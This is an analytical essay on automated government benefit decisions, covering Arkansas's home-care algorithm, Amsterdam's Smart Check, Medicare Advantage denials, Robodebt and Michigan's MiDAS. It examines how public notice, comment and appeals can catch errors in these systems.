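The seven plaintiffs lost an average of 43 percent of their hours, but they were not typical. Department data up to May 2016 showed that 47 percent of all recipients had lost hours and 43 percent had gained them. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the most severely disabled people had lost the most. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* estimates that about 4,000 people lost hours and notes that the department released no figures on the size of the cuts or increases. Without those figures, outsiders couldn't tell whether the algorithm had reduced care overall or mainly moved it from some people to others.

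The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials approved the program on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. State officials also argued that the nurses' discretion had invited favouritism, though recipients said there was no evidence of this. Brant Fries, who developed the system, told a reporter that he advises states to phase in cuts and let people adjust the results. He said Arkansas did not listen, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. A proper comment period could have brought both suggestions to the department before anyone lost care.

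In August 2015 the department published a 242-page packet for comment. The proposed rule inside mentioned RUGs. The notice at the front announced a new program name, the merger of two older programs and a higher payment rate for personal care, but did not mention RUGs. In December a letter told recipients that they would "continue to receive the same services". Someone who read only the notice and the letter had no reason to search the packet for a new way of calculating their hours.

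### The lawsuit and the emergency rule

Arkansas law requires agencies to give at least 30 days' notice of a proposed rule and to describe its substance or the issues involved. A rule is invalid if the agency has not substantially complied. In February 2017 Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs under RUGs. The state supreme court upheld his order that November, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win because the notice was inadequate. The court did not decide whether the algorithm allotted the right number of hours.

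On 14 May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it had "properly promulgated" the method. Three days later the department presented an emergency rule containing the same method to a legislative committee, which approved it. State law lets an agency skip public notice for up to 120 days if it finds an imminent peril to public health, safety or welfare. According to Davis, in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, the department argued that Griffen's ruling had created such a peril by leaving it no way to assess people.

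Griffen called this "a manufactured emergency", blocked the rule and held the department in contempt. The official who had signed the justification testified that she knew of no facts establishing an imminent peril.

The department then followed the ordinary procedure. Its new rule took effect on 1 October 2018, and Griffen lifted his ban a week later. The following April, Womack (2019) dismissed the department's appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* as moot, meaning that no live dispute remained. His opinion did not settle how closely an agency must follow the notice requirements to comply "substantially".

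A week later the supreme court reversed the contempt finding, five to two. The majority reasoned that the emergency procedure was a lawful way to adopt a rule, so the department had not broken the express terms of Griffen's order. Chief Justice Kemp dissented in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), arguing that the department had deliberately evaded the ban. The majority's reading leaves a large gap in the protection, because an agency that loses a case for lack of proper notice can bring back the same method for four months, again without notice, if lawmakers agree.

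### What the hearings changed

The department held five public hearings in July 2018, but the rule that followed still used the algorithm. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that two legislative health committees recommended rejecting the rule after recipients complained about their hours. A rules committee approved it anyway. Its chairman, Kim Hammer, told the recipients that they had been heard and that the algorithm was "not the system we want".

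By then, rejecting the rule had become much harder. The department maintained that it had no other approved method, and 1,869 new enrollees were still waiting to get any hours. Luke Mattingly, who runs a regional agency for older people, agreed that the cuts were wrong but said that 30 hours would be a big help to someone who had none. Legal Aid thought the nurses could go back to setting hours. If the hearings had taken place in 2015, lawmakers could have considered the algorithm while the old system was still working.

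The state dropped the algorithm in January 2019 and, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, began calculating hours from the minutes of help a person needed with each task. The hearings may have contributed, but the new rules were also part of a plan to slow Medicaid spending. They capped annual services at $30,000 for people with the greatest needs and $5,000 for those with the least. One critic complained that the nursing home association had been involved in the changes when "nobody else was" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette). That complaint fits the earlier evidence that business groups have more success in changing rules.

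Under the new method, 30 percent of the people on the program were also found ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who sued the state. The state later paid almost $500,000 to settle claims over its handling of the terminations. The Ledgerwood plaintiffs had won public hearings, and a different method followed within months, but neither the hearings nor the new method guaranteed them enough care.

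Better notice would not have exposed mistakes that existed only in the code. The company that turned the algorithm into software failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). Advocates discovered this only through litigation. For commenters to catch it, the department would also have had to publish test cases, such as the answers of an imaginary person with cerebral palsy and the hours the software assigned that person.

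Even the later written rules left things out. In 2021 Mattingly commented that they referred readers to an assessment manual that did not mention ARChoices or explain how the state set its tiers of care. The Arkansas Department of Human Services replied in *DHS Responses to Public Comments Regarding ARChoices in Homecare Renewal* (2021) that the rules referred to the manual to provide transparency. In another notice, the department proposed adding assessment instructions for ARChoices that were "already in practice" but missing from the manual.

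### Can an agency publish a model as a rule?

It can if the model is simple enough. Florida's administrative code, reproduced by Justia, contains the formula that sets budgets for clients of a state disability program. The agency adds a base value, values for age and living arrangements, and weighted answers to an assessment. It then squares the total:

budget before adjustment for available funding = (base value + age value + residence value + weighted answers)²

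The formula squares a person's total to get a budget in dollars. A 25-year-old in a standard residential facility starts with a total of 166.0487 (27.5720 + 47.8473 + 90.6294), which gives $27,572 if every answer scores zero. One point on question 23 adds 6.3555 to the total and about $2,151 to that budget. Because of the squaring, the same point adds more to the budget of someone whose total is already high. A commenter can work this out with a calculator and ask whether the agency intended it.

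Florida's agency can change one of these weights only by amending the rule, and the rule calls for a review through rulemaking after five years. The public has less control over the last step, in which the agency adjusts everyone's result to fit the money available.

Commenters would learn little from the printed weights of a large neural network. A more basic problem is that the agency can change who gets a benefit without changing the published rule. The table gives examples of such changes at a hypothetical housing-benefit agency, with a suggestion for when each should require new notice.

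| Change | Example | New notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The agency suspends payments above a risk score of 0.70 instead of 0.80 | Yes, because more honest tenants will lose payments |
| Training data | The agency adds records from fraud investigations in another city | Yes, if those records reflect a different policy or population |
| Retraining | The agency updates the model with last year's cases | Only if results change by more than a published limit |
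| Prompt | Staff tell a language model to treat a missing payslip as suspicious | Yes, because this is a policy on evidence |
| Vendor update | The supplier replaces the model inside its product | Only if results change by more than the limit |
| Correction | A programmer fixes code that ignored a medical condition | No, but the agency should reopen the affected cases |

American law does not clearly require public notice for all of these rules. It generally exempts policy statements and internal procedures, so an agency may argue that its model is exempt because it only helps staff choose which cases to examine. A private bank has no duty to invite public comment on its lending model.

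An agency could apply Caputo's proposal that rule-changing updates need a new procedure by running the same 10,000 past cases through the old and new versions and counting the people whose results differ. It should count losses and gains separately, because if 400 people lose a benefit and 400 others gain one, the total stays the same even though 800 results have changed. In Arkansas, 47 percent lost hours and 43 percent gained them, so an average could have hidden most of the disruption. The agency should also check small groups, since 50 losses matter more if nearly all fall on people with cerebral palsy.

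An agency could evade this test by splitting a large change into ten small updates, each below the limit. Comparing every update with the version the public last commented on would prevent this.

Requiring notice for every update would be excessive. With a 30-day minimum like Arkansas's, a model retrained monthly would always be open for comment. It would be more practical to ask the public about the permitted data, the threshold, the groups to check and the largest acceptable change in results. The agency could then retrain the model within those limits without another round of comment.

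### Amsterdam asks welfare recipients

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients before it used a model on them. The city started designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials hoped the model would flag fewer people and find more of the applications with errors. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits.

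In late 2021 the team presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other residents. The following March the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that the intrusion was out of proportion to the few irregularities Smart Check might find, and that the city's use of algorithms lacked democratic control. The team removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

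The city also had to decide what would count as fair treatment. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
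| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The second row suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, who were more likely to face a needless investigation. The third suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong. The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable, but it is political, and a statistician has no special authority to make it.

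To even out the results, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the rest. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This removed much of the gap between nationalities but made the model less fair to full-time parents.

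In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. When an applicant scored above 0.56, an enforcement employee checked whether they needed investigating. Another official made the final decision on benefits. Members of the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

The pilot produced more investigations, but they were barely more likely than before to find a problem. The bias also reversed, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two side by side.

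Openresearch.amsterdam describes the pilot more favourably, reporting better performance and fewer false alarms, but calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The Lighthouse account is easier to check because its code and data are published, although the city supplied the figures and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The threshold probably caused some of the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Raising the threshold would have produced fewer flags, but the reversed bias would have been harder to fix.

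Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The welfare recipients had recommended stopping 20 months earlier, but the city acted only when the pilot went badly. Their objection that the checks were out of proportion to the problem would have been valid even if the model had worked. The city let them influence which variables the model used, but it alone decided whether to use a model at all.

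### Public registers and Canada's questionnaires

Smart Check also has an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The entry, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, lists the model's purpose, its data and the human checks on its results. It dates from September 2025, almost two years after the city ended the pilot, and marks the model as out of use. Yet it describes the model as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer to almost all groups, and does not mention that the pilot cast doubt on both claims.

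Journalists learned much more by requesting the code and test results, which the city released. A register could require the same information and set a deadline for adding pilot results.

Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they launch a system that makes or supports decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the possible harm. The answers place the system at one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a human final decision. Departments must publish the results. The assessment forces officials to consider the risks early, and publication lets the public know that the system exists. But each department assesses its own system, and publishing the results does not require it to respond to objections, as notice and comment would.

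### Comments and rules written by AI

People can use language models to flood an agency with comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of the comments, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did about as well as guessing. Weiss then told the agency so that it could disregard them.

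The number of comments alone should not decide the outcome, because American agencies have to answer significant points and do not count comments as votes. False testimony is the greater danger, because an agency might treat an invented recipient's story of losing 20 hours of care as evidence. Faking testimony is harder at a public hearing like those in Arkansas, but many people who depend on home care would struggle to attend one.

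The same technology could help real recipients. With a language model, Ledgerwood could have searched Arkansas's 242-page packet and learned that the state planned to change how it set his hours. Caputo notes that agencies could also use AI to process large numbers of comments.

Software that sorts comments usually groups similar ones so that officials can read a summary of each group. This works well for 10,000 copies of a campaign letter, but less well for a comment like Mattingly's about the assessment manual, which might be the only one to make its point. Agencies could reduce the risk of overlooking such comments by having staff read every comment the software cannot group, along with a random sample of the rest.

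American agencies have also begun using AI on the rules themselves. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that an AI tool had reviewed more than 1,000 sections of federal housing regulations in under two weeks. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Public comment could catch mistakes in these drafts if officials read the objections. But if an agency also uses a model to summarise the comments and write its replies, a commenter's correction may reach officials only through the same model that made the error.

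## Do appeals correct the errors of automated systems?

An agency that misses a fault in its rules before using them may still learn of it from the people it refuses, if enough of them appeal and the agency acts on the results. Few people appealed even when humans made the decisions. Low appeal rates do more harm when software decides, because a single fault can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases.

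### Millions of untested denials

The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that cover more than half of those on Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and disabled people. The plans require prior authorization for many services, meaning the insurer must approve them in advance. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

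- Appeals: 4.1 million × 11.5% = about 470,000
- Reversals: 470,000 × 80.7% = about 380,000
- Denials never tested: 4.1 million − 470,000 = about 3.6 million

If only a tenth of the untested denials were wrong, some 360,000 errors stood, nearly as many as the appeals corrected.

The share of wrong denials was probably lower among untested cases than the 80.7 percent overturned on appeal, because doctors are more likely to appeal when they have good evidence. For a rough check, an earlier review by the inspector general of the US health department found that 13 percent of denied requests met traditional Medicare's coverage rules, according to O'Reilly, writing for the American Medical Association. At that rate, insurers would have wrongly denied about 530,000 requests in 2024. If every reversal corrected one of those, about 150,000 would remain. But KFF notes that some requests may simply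 have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. If that explains some of the reversals, more than 150,000 wrong denials would remain. One in ten is therefore no more than a plausible guess at the share of untested denials that were wrong.

Insurers also have a reason to concede appeals. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may find it better to concede them. An insurer could then save money by paying for denied care only when patients appeal.

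These figures cover decisions by both people and software, so they show how much an appeal system can miss but not how often software is wrong.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The new figures cover only the largest insurers and leave out urgent requests, and insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so the figures don't establish that appeals became less successful. Reversal rates were lower in privately managed Medicaid plans (47 percent) and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (43 percent), where no independent reviewer automatically checks the denials that insurers uphold.

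### Refused a nursing home bed

In June 2026 the HHS inspector general published two reports on care after a hospital stay. The reports used June 2024 data from 19 companies that together had about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026). The table combines figures from KFF's summary and from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026).

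| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

Of every 100 people refused a nursing facility, 18 appealed and 17 of those won. Among the three kinds of care, appeals succeeded most often for the one with the lowest appeal rate. Selection could explain this, since the few who appeal are likely to have the strongest cases, but these kinds of care differ in too many other ways to be sure. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* also reports that insurers' reversal rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14 to 86 percent.

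A successful appeal does not undo the delay caused by the initial denial. KFF reports that these denials delayed care by five to six days on average, which matters to someone recovering from a stroke.

The contractor naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests. It denied 14 percent of them, and insurers reversed 97 percent of the denials that people appealed. NaviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group and makes nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. The inspector general's summary does not say that nH Predict produced the denials. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that naviHealth also denied 73 percent of requests for long-term hospitals and 68 percent of requests for rehabilitation facilities. The company has told a court that it doesn't use nH Predict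 for either type of facility. If that is true, the program can't explain those rates.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) tells his story and explains the "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict. The figure comes from the lawsuit that Lokken's estate and other patients' families filed in 2023. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it has the same selection problem as KFF's figure. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. That is far below the inspector general's 18 percent, but that figure covers refused admissions, and Lokken lost coverage partway through his stay.

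The families allege that the company used the program in place of doctors' judgment. The company says it doesn't use the program to decide coverage. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson called the program a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need.

Medicare patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue. None of these patients had, but in February 2025 the judge excused them. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) relied on allegations that the insurer answered each successful appeal with a new denial, and that it paid the few claims that got near the end of the process, so that no patient ever received the final decision needed to go to court. The judge had to treat these allegations as true at that stage.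 If they are accurate, patients could win repeatedly without keeping their care or getting a ruling on how the company decides claims.

Most of the claims failed because federal law overrides them. The families can still argue that the company broke its contract, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and how an internal AI board oversaw it, but lets the company withhold the program's data, rules and source code. The documents may be enough to show who made the decisions, but probably not whether the program's estimates were accurate.

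*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set 6 December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial and gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent other patients. Those dates may slip, because in September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended a deadline for expert evidence and asked the parties to propose other extensions.

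### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared welfare records with tax records to find overpayments. People won appeals against their debts, but the software kept running. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) puts the total at 794,000 false or legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

The program calculated fortnightly income incorrectly. Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, and the program divided the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 (all amounts are in Australian dollars) in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. The program would spread her income over 26 fortnights and count $1,000 in each. For simplicity, suppose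 the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| Per fortnight | First half, working | Second half, unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings the program assumed | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit the program thought she was due | Not checked, as she made no claim | $100 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | $450 |

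Over 13 fortnights the program would claim $5,850 from someone who had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and the government's records already showed that many people on benefits had irregular incomes.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof. A government that says someone owes it money should have to prove it. Under Robodebt, the government instead told people about the mismatch and asked them to explain it online. If they couldn't, perhaps because they no longer had payslips from years earlier, it treated the average as evidence of the debt. Michigan likewise left people to disprove fraud accusations generated by its automated system.

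Before automation, staff had calculated about 20,000 such debts a year. Robodebt reached 20,000 a week.

### The rulings that changed nothing

Some people appealed, and some of them won. Carney sat on the tribunal that heard these cases, and in 2017 he ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. He is therefore an unusually well-informed critic of the scheme, but not a neutral one.

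The department did not appeal these rulings or apply them to anyone else. At the tribunal's first level, decisions were not published and did not bind the department in other cases. An appeal to the next level could have produced a public ruling against the whole method. By accepting each defeat, the department gave up only that debt and continued the scheme. Carney calls this "gaming" the review system.

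Only about one in 2,000 of the debts, or roughly 400, reached the tribunal. People first had to go through two internal reviews. Many must also have believed the letter, since a false debt calculated from real tax records looks convincing.

The Federal Court ended Robodebt, which the tribunal had been unable to do. In November 2019 the court declared a debt based on averaging unlawful, in a case that Deanna Amato brought and the government conceded. A class action followed. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law.

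The government had to repay or cancel $1.751 billion in debts. A settlement approved in 2021 added $112 million in compensation, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million. Carney puts the total, including costs, at $2.4 billion. Almost none of the people who benefited had appealed to the tribunal.

### Getting a ruling back into the system

Robodebt's errors were correlated, meaning that the same mistake recurred in many cases because one system decided them all. A successful appeal can fully correct a caseworker's misreading of a single payslip, but when a program miscalculates every irregular income, the appeal corrects only one person's case and leaves the same mistake in the others.

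Correlated errors ought to be easier to fix, because one correction can reach everybody, as it did with Florida's Medicaid letters. But somebody has to appeal first. If one person in 2,000 gets as far as a tribunal, a fault that affects 500 people has only a 22 percent chance of producing even one case:

chance of at least one appeal = 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^500 = about 22%

At Medicare Advantage's appeal rate of 11.5 percent, a fault affecting 20 people would have a 91 percent chance of prompting at least one appeal. This calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to appeal, so it overstates the chance when a fault affects people who all struggle with paperwork. Faults that affect small groups, such as the Arkansas program's mishandling of cerebral palsy, are the most likely to go unappealed.

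After someone wins, the agency has to find the other copies. Nobody had labelled the Robodebt cases, so when the Royal Commission wanted to know how many had reached the tribunal, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical earnings. An agency could avoid this by doing the following:

1. Make its decision records searchable by rule, data source and software version.
2. Ask the tribunal to state whether it found a mistake about the person or a fault in the method.
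3. If the method was at fault, stop using it and search for everyone it affected.
4. Decide those cases again without waiting for people to appeal.
5. Publish the ruling and the number of cases corrected.

The third step is expensive, and an agency that thinks the tribunal was wrong should be free to appeal, but not to leave the ruling unchallenged and carry on, as Australia's department did.

Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024, has a senior panel whose rulings other members must take into account. Its leaders can also refer a systemic problem to the department, the minister or an advisory council. A department that receives a referral must report within three months what it has done.

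The first referral, in December 2024, concerned another method of assigning earnings to fortnights. The department had already paused recovery of the affected debts, a much faster response than it made to the Robodebt rulings. But the advisory council declined to hold an inquiry, and the law doesn't guarantee that a department will fix the fault. The tribunal also missed a separate problem, in which an automated system unlawfully cancelled or cut some jobseekers' payments from April 2022. The responsible department eventually noticed it.

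Carney regards the new powers as necessary but far from sufficient, because so few wrong decisions reach the tribunal. People may not know that software was involved. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies must disclose when a program makes or substantially supports important decisions about people, but they need not explain how the program works. Automatic secrecy for cabinet documents had helped to hide how Robodebt worked, but the government rejected the Royal Commission's proposal to end it.

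### Disability budgets the tribunal may not set

A tribunal can correct a calculated amount only if the law lets it choose a different one. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for support such as carers and therapy. In December 2025 *Guardian Australia* reported plans for a computer program to generate people's support budgets from a standard assessment, starting in mid-2026. Staff could not change the result. The tribunal could order another assessment but would lose its power to alter a person's plan or restore the funding itself.

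A new assessment might help someone whose assessor wrote down the wrong answer, because it would put the right answer into the formula. It would not help someone whose answers were correct but whose condition the formula undervalued. That person could win the appeal, answer the same questions again and get the same budget. In Idaho, by contrast, a human could for a time raise a budget that a formula had calculated.

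The government has a reasonable argument for limiting discretion. If each tribunal member can set a budget, people with similar needs may get different amounts, just as similar asylum cases in the United States have had different outcomes. But consistency is only worth having if the formula is sound. Even without the power to set budgets, a tribunal could be allowed to rule that the formula fails a particular group and require the agency to revise it.

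### Appeals written with AI

Language models could lead more people to appeal. Free services such as Fight Health Insurance, launched in 2024, use AI to draft an appeal letter from an insurer's denial. Writing one used to take an evening and some knowledge of insurance rules, but may now take minutes. This could help many patients, because four in five appeals succeed and nearly nine in ten denials go unchallenged.

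An appeals process can improve greatly even as its success rate falls. If AI raised the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage to 50 percent, insurers would face about 2.05 million appeals instead of 470,000, based on 2024 figures. The additional appeals would probably be weaker. If only 30 percent of them succeeded, the number of reversals would still rise from 380,000 to about 850,000, even though the overall success rate would drop from 80.7 to about 42 percent and an insurer might complain that AI was producing frivolous appeals.

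The obvious drawback of making appeal letters easier to write is delay. Tribunals do not get more staff to handle the extra appeals, and people with urgent cases may have to wait behind people with hopeless ones. The president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes between workers and employers, has partly blamed AI tools for a steep rise in its caseload. AI drafts can also be unreliable. Language models have invented legal precedents in court filings, and someone without a lawyer would find it hard to notice.

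A model can turn a patient's notes into a persuasive appeal letter, but the letter won't necessarily supply the evidence the insurer wants, such as a test result that only the doctor has. In Robodebt cases, the most useful thing people could have learned from a model was that an average income doesn't prove what they earned in a particular fortnight.

### When AI helps decide the appeal

Agencies facing more appeals will be tempted to use AI themselves, and some already do. In September 2024 *Gizmodo* reported that Nevada planned to use Google's AI to analyse transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend decisions. A human referee would review each recommendation, and officials expected work that could take hours to take a few minutes instead. But courts reviewing such decisions generally accept the referee's findings of fact. If the model misread the testimony and the referee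 missed the error, perhaps through automation bias, the claimant might have no later chance to correct it.

The US Social Security Administration has used software more cautiously. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues describe its Insight program in *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report on AI in federal agencies. Insight checks draft disability decisions for about 30 kinds of possible error, such as internal contradictions. The judge decides first and the software then looks for mistakes, so a fault in Insight is more likely to leave an error in place than to create one.

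An appeal is supposed to give a case a fresh review, which is doubtful if the same language model recommended the refusal and reviews the appeal. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and all of them appeal to an AI reviewer that is right 90 percent of the time overall. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will correct about 900 of the refusals. If it repeats the first model's mistake in 80 percent of these cases, it will correct only 200, even with the same overall accuracy.

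Using a model from another company to review appeals helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The study didn't test benefit appeals, but models trained on much the same text could plausibly misread a medical letter in the same way.

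Using a different model to review appeals also helps little if it reads the same defective file. No reviewer, human or artificial, could have reliably corrected the debts raised by Robodebt while treating the averaged income as fact. The reviewer needs the payslips, or at least permission to reject a debt when there are none.

An agency can measure how independent a reviewer is of the first model by putting into the appeal queue cases that the model is known to have wrongly refused, and counting how many the reviewer catches. Most decisions in a random sample would be right to begin with, so a reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the first model could do well on them and still miss nearly every error that an appeal is meant to correct.

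## Must the hearing come before the decision takes effect?

An agency that must hear a person before it acts has a reason to hurry, because any delay holds up its own action. If it can act first, the delay harms the person instead, even if they later win an appeal. They may lose a home before anyone looks at the evidence.

The burden of proof matters most when records are missing, as they often were under Robodebt. If nobody still has the payslip, whichever side has to prove its case loses. Giving the person good reasons and full access to the file doesn't help, because the file doesn't contain the answer. Michigan acted before a hearing and also put the burden of proof on the person accused.

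### How a mismatch became fraud in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in current claims and in claims up to six years old. According to the plaintiffs' account in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS flagged any difference between what a claimant and an employer had reported. The plaintiffs said it also averaged income over a three-month quarter, a method like the one Robodebt later used, and so treated a week with no reported income as a lie.

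MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits, with options such as "I needed the money". It did not state what the agency suspected. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, people had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they didn't reply, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did the same for certain answers, even from people who also said they had made a mistake, and it had no means of distinguishing a mistake from a lie.

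A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. But the firm had also recommended that the form explain the accusation and the possible penalty, and that an examiner review each decision the system proposed. The agency's new form explained neither, and from 2013 to 2015 the agency decided many cases without an examiner's review.

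After a fraud finding, the agency sent people two notices with the same title and form number. In one, it explained why it thought it had overpaid them. In the other, it accused them of misleading it but didn't say why it thought they had done so on purpose. It also demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. People had 30 days to appeal, after which the state could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

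Many people had stopped claiming benefits years earlier and no longer checked their online accounts, and others had moved. Kristen Mendyk's notices went to an old address, and the state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between 2014 and 2016. She later accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill was $34,475, of which $28,380 was penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

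Khadija Cole's notice listed earnings of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. Real wages can be that regular, but averaging also produces identical figures. The agency demanded $4,706 for those weeks and a penalty of $18,824. Her case shows how little the agency needed to establish before it sent the bill, though it doesn't prove that the finding was wrong, because Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy.

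The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. According to a later ruling by the district court, a US Labor Department official told the agency's director the next month that people must have a chance to rebut an allegation before any finding of fraud, and that an automated system may not make the finding. The director replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit.

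### Where the 93 percent comes from

The two figures usually given for MiDAS, nearly 40,000 people accused and a 93 percent error rate, come from different counts. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) combines them in one sentence.

The 93 percent figure comes from a review that the agency finished in late 2016, according to FOX 17 (2016), although the appeals court credited it to the state's auditor. The review covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, out of about 53,600. The agency overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462 (Associated Press (2017)), then reviewed the rest. The final results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

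| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review: decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review: decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review: started by computer, then passed to staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The full review implies about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent of the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved only another 4,955 cases. The agency's final count of people was 49,910, higher than the 40,000 it had estimated that May.

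The agency said that in most reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. They might still have had to repay the benefit, but not to pay a penalty of up to four times that amount.

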